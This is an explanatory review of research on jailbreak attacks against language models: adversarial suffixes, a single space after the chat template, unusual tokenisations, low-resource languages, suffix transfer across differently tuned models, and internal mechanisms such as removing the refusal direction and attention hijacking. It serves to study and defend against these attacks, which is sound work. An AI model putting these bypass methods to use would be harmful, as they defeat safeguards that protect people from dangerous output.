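A readable suffix can still be slightly unusual. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) assembled 1,012 harmful requests with optimised suffixes, 612 of them from three methods designed to keep text fluent. They then chose 1,012 harmless prompts whose perplexities followed the same distribution as those of the 612. Whole-prompt perplexity couldn't distinguish attacks from harmless prompts. On six models, a random attack had higher perplexity than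 a random harmless prompt between 46% and 51% of the time. The matching guaranteed a result near 50%, but it was possible only because enough real questions had perplexities in that range. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual collection.

Detectors applied to shorter stretches of the prompt did much better. The best chunked filter for each model ranked the pair correctly 77% to 91% of the time. On Llama-2-7B, a running total of how surprising the tokens were ranked it correctly 92% of the time, compared with 46% for the average over the whole prompt, probably because averaging hides the oddity of the suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues included 200 ordinary GCG suffixes, which are easier to detect than fluent ones, so the figures for fluent suffixes alone would probably be lower. They also measured only detection, so their results don't show that the oddity is what makes a suffix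 work.

### One extra space

The experiments so far make attacks more natural. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) instead made plain harmful requests less natural by adding a single space. They discovered the effect through a mistake in another experiment.

A chat system puts the user's message into a template, a fixed text with labels that show who is speaking. Vicuna's template ends with "ASSISTANT:", and the model writes its reply after that. Lin and colleagues put the space after this final label, where someone using an ordinary chat window can't add anything. They sent each model 100 AdvBench requests and counted a response as harmful if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a set list.

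| Model | Without the space | With the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The rate rose sharply for five of the nine models. Falcon had already answered most of the requests, and MPT changed little. Larger models could be affected too. The rate for Qwen2-72B rose from zero to 37%. The space had no such effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5, but other single characters raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from zero to as much as 33% and GPT-3.5's from 19% to as much as 58%.

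A test that counts refusal phrases can misclassify nonsense as compliance, because nonsense usually contains none of those phrases. Lin and colleagues checked 80 responses by hand and agreed with the automatic judgement on 74. They noticed that gibberish was more common with characters other than the space, so the compliance rates for those characters may be too high.

Their explanation starts with how tokenisers handle spaces. A tokeniser usually merges a space with the word after it, so a space on its own is a rare token. Lin and colleagues examined six tokenisers on a sample of 10,000 web texts, and with five of them a number followed the lone space at least 96% of the time. A model that has learned this pattern may follow the space with a numbered list, which is a natural way to begin answering a request for instructions.

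The responses partly support this. No model began its reply with a number when the space was absent. With the space, Guanaco did so 98% of the time, Mistral 97% and Vicuna 82%. But ChatGLM and the original Llama never began with a number, even though they were among the five models that changed most. Rarity can't be the whole explanation either, because many of the other effective characters are common in training data. Lin and colleagues emphasize the contexts in which a token appears more than its rarity.

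This explanation works even if refusal is no weaker on unusual input. If a lone space usually comes before a list item, it could make the reference model more likely to start answering while the effective margin stays the same. Lin and colleagues didn't test the models before safety tuning, so we can't separate these effects. The space also sits where a refusal would normally begin, so it may exploit shallow safety tuning in much the same way as a prefilled "Sure", even though a space has no meaning.

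### The same text in different tokens

A tokeniser normally splits each text in one way, but its vocabulary allows many others. Llama 3's tokeniser, for example, splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", although "peng" and "uin" are also in its vocabulary. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) used these alternative splits to change a model's input tokens without changing the text.

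Geh and colleagues found that models could still understand text tokenised in non-standard ways. They gave 15 multiple-choice questions, in random alternative tokenisations, to versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell gradually as the tokenisation moved further from the standard one. They then tokenised a request for malware in the same way. All three models gave more compliant answers when the tokenisation was far enough from the standard one, although Llama 3's compliance fell again at the largest distances, perhaps because it understood the request less well.

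These tokenisations were random, not selected by a search for making the model comply, so the result is better evidence of weaker refusal than any successful GCG suffix could be. But it concerns only one request. For a broader test, Geh and colleagues searched for tokenisations that made compliance more likely on three sets of harmful requests. The table gives average scores on AdvBench, where 0 means a refusal or useless answer and 1 means a fully compliant and useful one.

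| Model | Standard tokens | Unusual tokens | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Geh and colleagues attribute this to the different scales of pretraining and safety tuning. During pretraining, a model sees so much text that it learns what many unusual tokenisations mean. Safety tuning uses far less data, so refusal may not extend to as many of them. This explanation is a version of mismatched generalisation and fits the scores well, but they didn't test it by varying the amount of safety data. Services that accept only text aren't directly exposed, because they tokenise every message themselves.

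Jain and colleagues got a weaker result two years earlier, when they randomly broke tokens into smaller ones as a possible defence. At a moderate level of disruption, the share of plain harmful requests that succeeded rose from 6% to 11% on Vicuna and from 31% to 33% on Guanaco, but fell from 78% to 73% on Falcon. They concluded that models are worse at refusing when tokenisation is disrupted. This seems true of Guanaco at higher levels of disruption, but the changes at the moderate level are small.

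Breaking up the tokens also made GCG attacks less effective, reducing their success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. The models refused more often even though the text had become even less natural as model input. The suffixes evidently depended more on particular tokens than on being strange in general.

Llama 3 gave a similar result when Geh and colleagues combined a GCG suffix with an unusual tokenisation of the request. The combination scored 0.11, compared with 0.28 for the tokenisation alone. They had chosen the tokenisation without the suffix, so the two may have interfered with each other. They also suggest that Meta may have trained Llama 3 on known jailbreak methods. Either way, adding more unnatural text didn't reliably make the model more compliant.

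Another of their tests used LlamaGuard, a separate model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. It wrongly labelled 3.3% of the plain AdvBench requests as safe. Adding GCG suffixes barely changed that rate (3.7%), but unusual tokenisations raised it to 16.2%. On the other two sets of requests, the suffixes made LlamaGuard miss fewer. Since LlamaGuard doesn't write an answer, a tendency to begin one can't explain its errors. The unusual tokenisations seem to have made the harm harder to recognise, whereas adding gibberish after a normally tokenised request did not.

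A chat model may recognise harm differently from LlamaGuard, and the attacks weren't designed to fool LlamaGuard. Still, the LlamaGuard result is a reason to be careful about assuming that findings on altered requests also hold for adversarial suffixes, which leave the request itself in ordinary tokens.

### Languages with less training data

A request can also be natural to people but poorly represented in training. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023), cited by Lin and colleagues, found that models that refuse reliably in English and Chinese often give harmful answers to the same requests in languages with little training data. These requests look normal to someone who speaks the language, so they fit the safety-tuning explanation better than gibberish does. They also involve no token search and no extra words asking the model to comply.

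Translating the request may still change more than refusal. A model might only partly understand the request, or might have learned to answer differently from the text available in that language. Here too, only a comparison with the reference model could separate these effects from weaker refusal.

How improbable a language looks depends on how it is measured. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests and ran them through their bigram filter, which was built from an officially English-only collection of text. The filter rejected 69% of the Finnish translations and 60% of the Hungarian ones, but only 0.3% of the English originals. It rejected none of the Chinese or Korean translations, although those languages are no closer to English than Finnish is. The tokeniser and the stray foreign text in the collection probably matter more than similarity to English. The experiment tested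 only the filter, so it doesn't show whether models refuse less often in Finnish.

### Separating the three senses

The experiments change different aspects of the input. The judgements about safety data in the table below are educated guesses, because developers rarely publish that data.

| Input | Readable to people | Probable under the model | Covered by safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | No | No | Probably not |
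| Handwritten jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Space after the template | Looks unchanged | Unusual at that position | Probably not |
| Unusual tokenisation | Unchanged | No | Probably not |
| Language with little training data | Yes, to its speakers | Often less so | Probably very little |

Readability to people is the easiest to rule out as the deciding factor, because the unusual tokenisations contain exactly the same text as the requests the models refused, and the extra space is practically invisible. Readability may still matter indirectly, because developers train models on text written by people, most of which is readable.

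The effect of probability is harder to separate from the effect of coverage in the safety data. That data consists mostly of ordinary text in major languages with standard tokenisation, so text to which a model assigns low probability is usually missing from it. A perplexity limit changes both probability and coverage, and it also leaves the search fewer possible strings. Handwritten jailbreaks show that a model can fail to refuse even when the text is probable, but they also contain reasons to comply, which a single space doesn't.

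Lin and colleagues came closest to changing coverage directly. They fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 samples from LIMA, a general instruction dataset, but put a space token in front of the samples for one copy. They tested both with the extra space in the template. The copy trained without the extra space gave harmful responses to 99% of the requests, and the copy trained with it to 23%. Both had seen the same instructions and answers, so the second had no additional examples of refusal. It may have learned that an ordinary reply can follow a space, so that its existing tendency to refuse worked again. Punctuation marks could still get harmful responses from it, so what it learned about spaces didn't extend to every similar character.

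## Comparisons of models tuned in different ways

Lin and colleagues could trace the change in Vicuna's behaviour to a single space because they trained both copies themselves. The developers of Llama 2 and Gemma haven't published their safety data, so outsiders can't do the same with those models, but they can run one attack on many finished models and see which kinds of tuning are associated with resistance to it.

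### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy tested suffixes on 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), the journal version of their 2024 paper. Six of the models had preference tuning for safety: two sizes each of Gemma and Llama 2, and two versions of Starling. The other seven were two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco, plus Koala, MPT and OpenChat.

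In each setting, Meade and colleagues ran GCG three times, for up to 24 hours per run. Each run searched for one suffix that would work on 25 requests at once. They took the requests from a subset of AdvBench chosen for variety, because the full collection is repetitive (25 of its requests contain the word "bomb"). LlamaGuard labeled the responses. The researchers checked 256 of these labels by hand, and their agreement with LlamaGuard was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

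Their measure of success is how many percentage points the suffix adds to the rate of harmful responses, with any decrease counted as zero. If a model answers 20% of the plain requests and 30% of the attacked ones, the score is 10 points. Some of these models answer many harmful requests without a suffix, and a raw success rate would count those answers as successes for the suffix too. With 25 requests, each additional harmful response adds 4 points.

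Suffixes optimised on Vicuna, or on Vicuna and Guanaco together, barely raised the rate on any of the six preference-tuned models. They worked to some extent on MPT, Guanaco-7B and Koala. Meade and colleagues also tried two attacks that produce more natural text. BEAST builds a suffix from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and AutoDAN evolves fluent prompts. Neither transferred well from Vicuna to the preference-tuned models.

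Running the search directly on a preference-tuned model also often failed. The three suffixes for Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its attack success rate by 4 points on average. Two of them worked on none of the 25 requests, so the third must have raised the rate by 12 points, or three requests. Suffixes for one size of Llama 2 didn't work reliably on the other.

A few of the suffixes that worked contained readable instructions. One for Gemma-7B ended with words about "expressing language alphabetically" and the name Yoda. Gemma answered one harmful request in imitation of Yoda's speech and another as an alphabetical list. This is an anecdote, but it looks like the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues describe, with a harmless instruction about style leading the model to answer.

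### A copy of Llama 2's refusals

Meade and colleagues then studied models that had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone, including several they trained themselves. The table shows how often some of these models, and two preference-tuned ones, gave harmful responses to plain requests, averaged over five sets of requests. The figures come from the 2024 version of their paper.

| Model | How it learned to refuse | Harmful responses, no suffix |
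|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Preference tuning | 0.00% |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference tuning | 1.02% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Imitating Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.20% |
| Saferpaca-7B | Instruction data with added safety examples | 2.10% |
| SelfAlign-7B | Examples a base model wrote from a few guidelines | 4.81% |
| Vicuna-7B | Imitating ChatGPT | 12.02% |
| Koala-7B | Imitating larger chat models | 20.41% |

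Vicuna and Koala were less safe to begin with, so it is no surprise that suffixes worked on them. Meade and colleagues made DistilLlama2-7B to test whether a model that learns from Llama 2's answers also inherits its resistance to suffixes. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on conversations in which Llama-2-7B-Chat had written the replies.

Among these models, reliable refusal of plain requests did not guarantee resistance to adversarial suffixes. DistilLlama2-7B refused plain requests about as reliably as Llama-2-7B-Chat and slightly more reliably than Starling-7B-β. But after 100 steps of the suffix search, suffixes had raised the rate of harmful responses by at least 40 points on DistilLlama2-7B, Saferpaca-7B, SelfAlign-7B and Vicuna-7B, while Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β were still at zero.

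Suffixes found on the models with only supervised fine-tuning also worked on requests not used in the search, including requests for hate speech and on controversial topics. For the four such models whose results Meade and colleagues discuss in detail, the increase in attack success was larger on 25 new AdvBench requests than on the original 25. The weakness therefore isn't tied to particular requests, although the requests were all short and similar in style.

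The theory allows two models to behave almost identically on ordinary requests but very differently on requests with a suffix. DistilLlama2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat are a real example. They have the same base model and vocabulary, so the difference must come from their tuning.

The difference between the models could mean that Llama 2's tuning covers unnatural text and the copy's doesn't, or that Llama 2 refuses more firmly on every kind of text. A test with plain requests can't show which is true, because both models already comply with almost none of them.

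Suppose one model has a 1 in 500 chance of complying with a plain harmful request and another has a 1 in a million chance (the numbers are invented). On a few hundred requests, they would look much the same. A suffix that raises the log-odds of complying by 7 in both models would raise the first model's chance to 69% and the second's to 0.1%. This difference comes entirely from the models' starting chances, since the example doesn't assume that refusal is weaker on unnatural text.

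The failure of AutoDAN and BEAST fits this second possibility fairly well. If preference tuning had helped mainly against gibberish, fluent attacks like these should have kept working on the preference-tuned models. But Meade and colleagues tested the two attacks on those models only with text optimised on Vicuna, and an attack may fail to transfer for many other reasons.

### Why Zou and colleagues got 84%

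Llama 2's resistance is hard to reconcile with the original GCG results. Zou and colleagues report that a single suffix worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat for 88% of the 25 requests used in the search and 84% of new requests.

Both studies found Llama 2 harder to attack than Vicuna. Zou and colleagues also searched for a separate suffix for each request and tested AutoPrompt, an older search method that changes one position at a time.

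| Attack in Zou and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | 99% | 56% |
| GCG, one suffix for 25 requests, tested on new ones | 98% | 84% |
| AutoPrompt, one suffix for 25 requests, tested on new ones | 98% | 35% |

The studies disagree about how hard Llama 2 is to break. Part of the apparent conflict comes from model size, since the 4-point increase is for the 13B model and the 84% is for the 7B model. But when Boreiko and colleagues ran GCG on both sizes, it did only eight points better on the smaller one, so size alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large. In their comparison, GCG also worked nearly as well on Starling-7B as on Vicuna-13B, which would be surprising if Starling were extremely hard to break.

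Chance probably matters a lot. Zou and colleagues' 84% comes from one suffix, whereas Meade and colleagues average over three. If one search in three found a suffix that worked on 84% of requests and the other two found nothing, the average would be 28%, but a single run would give either 84% or zero. In the table, a suffix made for a single request would be expected to beat one that has to work on 25, as it narrowly does for Vicuna, but on Llama 2 the shared suffix did much better. That could partly be luck, though optimising over many requests may also push the search toward more general suffixes.

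Meade and colleagues found similar variation with other attacks. BEAST's published success rate on Vicuna-7B was 95% for the requests used in the search, but three new runs averaged 33%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. For AutoDAN on the same model, the published figure was 98% and the new average was 47%. Preference tuning and a different kind of judge can't explain these drops, because Vicuna has no preference tuning and the new runs used the same kind of judge as the original GCG paper. Some new results were higher than the published ones. AutoDAN prompts optimised on Vicuna worked on 97% of requests to Guanaco-7B, compared with a published 71%.

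The judge could explain some of the gap between the GCG results. Meade and colleagues describe the original judge as a list of refusal phrases, which Zou and colleagues say they supplemented with human judgement where necessary. Such a list can mistake harmful answers for refusals and harmless answers for successful attacks. It includes the word "illegal", so it would count ChatGPT's hot-wiring tutorial from Kolter's demonstration as a refusal. When a suffix led Starling to answer a request about shoplifting with "Sure" and then advice on how *not* to steal, the opening contained no refusal phrase. LlamaGuard should handle both cases better, but it was given at most 64 tokens of each response, so a harmful answer with a long preamble might still look harmless.

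The choice of requests may also matter. Finding one suffix that works for 25 varied requests is probably harder than finding one for 25 that overlap. In a repetitive collection, some of the "new" requests will also be close to ones the search has already used. Search length doesn't explain the lower numbers, because Meade and colleagues ran their searches for more than three times as many steps on average.

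Meade and colleagues also repeated a transfer experiment from the original paper, using that paper's kind of requests, judge and shorter searches. For Vicuna, Guanaco and MPT, their results were similar to those of Zou and colleagues. The same suffixes didn't work on Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which Zou and colleagues had given no transfer figure. This largely settles the disagreement about transfer between open models, because it shows that the original paper tested models that were easier to attack. The disagreement about direct attacks remains open, because Meade and colleagues don't report repeating the search that reached 84%. Several new runs of that search on Llama-2-7B-Chat, scored by both judges, would do much to resolve it.

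Later searches have broken preference-tuned models more reliably. For instance, *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports a higher success rate than GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with success judged by whether responses contained refusal phrases.

When GCG fails on a preference-tuned model, the model may still have working suffixes that the search didn't find in the time available. Meade and colleagues make the same point and claim only that GCG can't find such suffixes reliably.

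### What else differs between the models

Even if the contrast is real, preference tuning may not be the cause. Llama-2-Chat and DistilLlama2-7B differ in much more than the training method. Meta trained Llama-2-Chat in several stages on its own safety data, while DistilLlama2-7B learned only from the finished model's replies to a collection of user conversations. Saferpaca-7B's training data included 2,000 safety examples. A model trained on many more harmful requests, in more varied wording, might refuse more firmly whichever method its developers used.

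Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problems, is an especially awkward confound. Meade and colleagues note that several of the preference-tuned models had been through a great deal of it. Training on the manipulative prompts it produces could teach a model to keep refusing when a request comes with something strange attached, and developers could also use those prompts in supervised fine-tuning.

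The models also received different system messages, the standing instructions that a chat system places before the conversation. Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat got a long message telling them to be safe, to avoid harmful or illegal content, and to explain what was wrong with a question that didn't make sense. That last instruction is useful when a prompt ends in gibberish. Vicuna and Guanaco got a short message about being helpful, detailed and polite.

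The safety system message might explain one of the exceptions. OpenChat resisted suffixes from other models despite having no preference tuning for safety, and it had the same message as Llama 2. But the message can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma resisted transferred suffixes without any system message, and DistilLlama2-7B was vulnerable to them even though Meade and colleagues had trained it with Llama 2's message.

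Gemma and Starling also split text into tokens differently from Llama 2, so a suffix optimised on Vicuna reaches them as a different sequence of tokens. This can't make transfer easier, but it doesn't always prevent it, since Zou and colleagues found transfer between models with different vocabularies. Direct attacks avoid the problem by optimising the suffix on the target model itself, but the direct results on preference-tuned models come from GCG alone.

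### One model before and after preference tuning

The journal version adds a fairer test, which uses one base model and one dataset and changes only the tuning method. Meade and colleagues trained two versions of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a small base model, on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. They used supervised fine-tuning for one version and DPO for the other.

The attack succeeded as quickly on the DPO version as on the other, and the suffixes ended up about equally effective on both. Meade and colleagues suspect that the model was too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly, and they may well be right. Still, the tuning method made no visible difference in the one comparison where little else changed. The large differences all come from comparisons between models that also differed in many other ways, and Meade and colleagues accept that data and scale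 may also matter.

Tests on larger models also give little evidence that preference tuning helps. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs for half of the attacks to succeed, which is a better way to compare models than a success rate at an arbitrary stopping point. One of its comparisons uses Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of tuning. The attacks were GCG and PAIR, which uses a second language model to write and revise readable jailbreaks.

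The version with only supervised fine-tuning was the most robust. Neither attack reached a 50% success rate on it within the computation allowed. Robustness was lower after DPO, and also after the final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, than after fine-tuning. This is the opposite of what we would expect if preference tuning made models resist suffixes.

The same paper compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had additional reinforcement learning for safety. GCG reached 50% on the safety-trained version but never on the ordinary one. The extra training did help with some kinds of harmful request, most of all those for expert advice and disinformation.

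These results count against a general rule that preference tuning protects against suffixes, but they don't show that it does harm. Developers use the later training stages for many purposes besides refusal, such as making answers more helpful, and that training may have weakened refusals that the fine-tuning stage had taught. If so, the effect of preference tuning depends on what the preference data rewards.

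*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Its method uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to back out of an unsafe answer it has begun. The resulting models resisted GCG, although neither the fine-tuning nor the reinforcement learning included any GCG-style strings. According to the paper, reinforcement learning makes models more robust than learning corrections through supervised fine-tuning can. This is a developer's assessment of its own method, and it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of learning to backtrack. But if the result holds up, training on ordinary text can produce safe behaviour that extends to gibberish, at least when the behaviour doesn't depend on getting the first few words right.

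### How the two methods generalise on ordinary tasks

Researchers have long suspected that RLHF generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, whatever the task. If so, the contrast between Llama 2 and its copy would be less surprising.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models built on LLaMA-7B. One set learned to summarise Reddit posts and was then tested on news articles. Another learned to follow instructions and was then tested on instructions from other sources and on a harder set in which each prompt contained several steps. GPT-4 compared every response with a reference answer. The researchers also tested best-of-N, which generates 16 responses from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

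RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test set, both familiar and unfamiliar. But a model can do better on unfamiliar tasks because it is better at everything, so Kirk and colleagues also measured how much each model's performance dropped from familiar to unfamiliar tasks. The drop was about the same for both methods on news articles and on instructions from other sources, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons rose by around 3.5 points on those instructions. The drop was much smaller for RLHF only on the instructions with several steps.

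Kirk and colleagues could separate better generalisation from better overall performance because their models' scores on familiar tasks were far enough below perfect to compare. Llama 2 and its copy can't be compared this way because their refusal rates on plain requests are both nearly perfect.

Kirk and colleagues also found that their reward model for summaries chose the same response as human annotators 76% of the time on Reddit posts and 72% on news articles. It therefore generalised well to prompts outside its training data, at least when those prompts were in ordinary English. RLHF made summaries of the same post much less varied. If it does the same to refusals, it would make the rare compliant answer less likely, a difference that tests with plain requests can't detect. Kirk and colleagues didn't measure refusals, so this is a guess.

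These experiments differ greatly from tests of adversarial suffixes. News articles are unlike Reddit posts, but both are in fluent English, and nobody chose the articles to make the model fail. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the tuning method, because RLHF starts from the fine-tuned model and adds preference data.

More recent work focuses on the data rather than the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that fine-tuned models seem to memorise because developers train them with fixed prompt wording. When the researchers varied the prompts and included worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on tests of decision-making. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) likewise finds that the source and amount of data strongly affect how well fine-tuning generalises. Fine-tuning could outperform reinforcement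 learning when it used a carefully mixed dataset and had as many generated responses to draw on.

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), researchers trained models on one task about their own behaviour and tested them on others. Performance fell overall with all three training recipes that included supervised fine-tuning, but rose with all three that used only reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the decline to the fixed format of the fine-tuning examples, which the models kept using when a new task required a different one.

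That diagnosis is close to the one in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, even though the results point in opposite directions. In both cases, the model learned a narrow habit from narrow examples. None of these experiments involved refusal, but the same problem could explain DistilLlama2-7B's vulnerability. It learned when to refuse from replies to ordinary conversations, and a request followed by gibberish looks nothing like those. If so, a fine-tuned copy that had also seen Llama 2's replies to strange and manipulative prompts should be much harder to break, even without preference tuning. Meade and colleagues didn't train such a copy.

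## Measurements inside the model

Success rates record only whether a model refused, so they can't show whether Llama 2 refuses more firmly than its fine-tuned copy or whether its tuning covers more kinds of text. With open models, researchers can also read the numbers the network computes before it answers. They can use these numbers to see where a suffix takes effect and to compare suffixes that work with equally strange strings that don't.

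### The refusal direction

The chat models in these studies are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Every layer adds to these numbers. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. Each head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so more attention to one part of the prompt leaves less for the rest. The remaining components process each token separately, so a suffix can influence the answer only through attention.

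A token can attend only to itself and to the tokens before it. Since the request comes before the suffix, the activations of the request's tokens are the same whether or not a suffix follows. The suffix can change only what comes later, including the closing tokens of the chat template, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the activations of the last closing token.

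*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, looks for refusal at these closing tokens. For each of 13 open chat models, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones. This difference of means is a direction in the space of possible activations.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, r = (0.6, 0.8). The strength of this direction in an activation x is x · r, so for (3, 2) it is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. Removing the direction means subtracting that much of it:

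x′ = x − (x · r) r

This turns (3, 2) into (0.96, −0.72), which has zero strength along r. Adding the direction means adding the full difference, (3, 4), which moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one.

Two averages almost always differ, and the difference may have nothing to do with refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore calculated a candidate direction for every layer and closing token, and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests. When they removed this direction throughout the network, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer. When they added it, models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

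The 13 models include some with only supervised fine-tuning (Qwen and Yi) and some with preference tuning (Gemma and Llama), so both kinds of tuning can produce refusal with this structure. But a single direction doesn't always account for all of a model's refusals. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 80% of 159 harmful requests without a system message, but only 23% with its default system message about safety.

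### An effective suffix and random ones

Arditi and colleagues then studied an adversarial suffix that works on many requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one three times: alone, with the effective suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. They also ran 128 harmless requests. For each prompt, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activations and the refusal direction. This similarity is the strength along r divided by the length of the activation, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

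The similarity was very high for the plain harmful requests and stayed high with the random suffixes. With the effective suffix, it fell to about the level of the harmless requests.

The random suffixes did not suppress the refusal direction, although they were presumably about as unnatural as the effective one, since Cherepanova and Zou found that optimised prompts and random tokens have roughly the same perplexity. Unnatural text alone is therefore not enough to switch off refusal in this model, at least when the request itself is in plain English.

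The weaker claim may still be true, because activation along the refusal direction could stay high with a random suffix and still be somewhat lower than with ordinary text after the request. The search would then have less activation left to suppress. Testing this requires comparing random tokens with irrelevant but readable sentences of the same length. Arditi and colleagues compared the random suffixes only with the plain request and the effective suffix.

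They also warn that this analysis covers one suffix and one model. The model is small and, by their classification, has had only supervised fine-tuning, so it belongs to the group that Meade and colleagues found easier to break.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) extended the result to other models in a larger study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes for each of four models: Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. On each model, the three most successful suffixes strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while the three least successful ones reduced it only slightly. The unsuccessful suffixes are a useful second control because they came from the same search and had no constraint on readability either, so being gibberish can't alone explain why a suffix works.

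### Attention to the suffix displaces the request

Arditi and colleagues examined how the adversarial suffix suppressed refusal in Qwen by looking at the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. On a plain harmful request, these heads attended mainly to the request. When the suffix was added, their attention moved to the suffix and their contribution to refusal dropped sharply. Random suffixes of the same length shifted their attention much less.

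*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, tests whether this displacement makes the attack work. The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma 2 2B and blocked the closing tokens from attending to the suffix, and nearly all the attacks failed. Only some failed when the researchers instead blocked the words of the answer from attending to it. The suffix therefore has most of its effect just before the response begins.

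One possible reason is that the closing tokens determine whether the answer starts with something like "Sure", and the rest follows from that. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by starting the answer with an agreement. For most suffixes, blocking attention to the suffix still made more than 60% of the attacks fail. The suffix evidently does more than produce the opening words, although GCG's loss requires only those.

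They also ran the test in reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests, then copied what attention had added at the closing tokens from each successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though their text hadn't changed. Also copying the values for the first few tokens of the answer helped only a little more.

To compare different kinds of suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last closing token. If t is everything that attention adds to that token in a layer, and s is the part that comes from the suffix, then the suffix's share is

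(s · t) / (t · t)

For example, if the suffix adds (4, 2) and the request adds (1, −1), the total is (5, 1). The suffix's share is 22/26, or 85%, and the request's is 4/26, or 15%.

The researchers added six kinds of suffix to the same 30 harmful requests:

- random characters or words
- irrelevant natural text, such as a historical fact
- instructions about style
- forceful instructions to begin with something harmless, such as a greeting
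- forceful instructions to agree and cooperate, which work as a handwritten jailbreak
- GCG suffixes

In the upper half of the network, GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as the other kinds of suffix. Successful ones also greatly reduced the request's contribution. In one example, the request's influence began to fade around the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated after the fifteenth.

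Here too, random text doesn't behave like an effective suffix. The handwritten jailbreak also displaced the request less than the GCG suffixes did, which suggests that optimised and readable attacks differ. But the comparison doesn't isolate readability, because the GCG suffixes came from a long search on this model and the handwritten instructions didn't. A readable suffix from an equally thorough search might displace the request just as much.

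Displacement is also stronger in suffixes that work on many requests. For 350 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared each suffix's average contribution with the share of harmful requests on which it succeeded. The rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both measures rank the suffixes identically. The first and last layers showed no such correlation. The relation also held when they used only attacks that the model had refused, so it isn't merely a by-product of the model being about to comply.

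The researchers tested a possible defence by reducing the strongest 1% of the contributions that the user's message makes to the closing tokens, without identifying which tokens belonged to a suffix. On sets of attacks that initially succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two general tests fell by at most about two percentage points. The attacks that still worked may depend on weaker contributions or on something else.

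This account of attention fits strings at the end of a prompt better than strings elsewhere. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) compares successful GCG suffixes with successful GCG prefixes, which come before the request, on a Llama model. The suffixes received more attention in later layers, as in earlier work, but the prefixes received more in early layers and relatively little in later ones. An optimised string can therefore succeed without high attention in the later layers. Suffixes may receive some of their later-layer attention because they sit right next to the closing tokens.

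### What predicts transfer

Ball and colleagues looked for measurable properties that predict whether a suffix made for one request will work on another. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions, then paired each suffix with the other 99 questions, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. A language model judged the responses, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

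They measured four properties:

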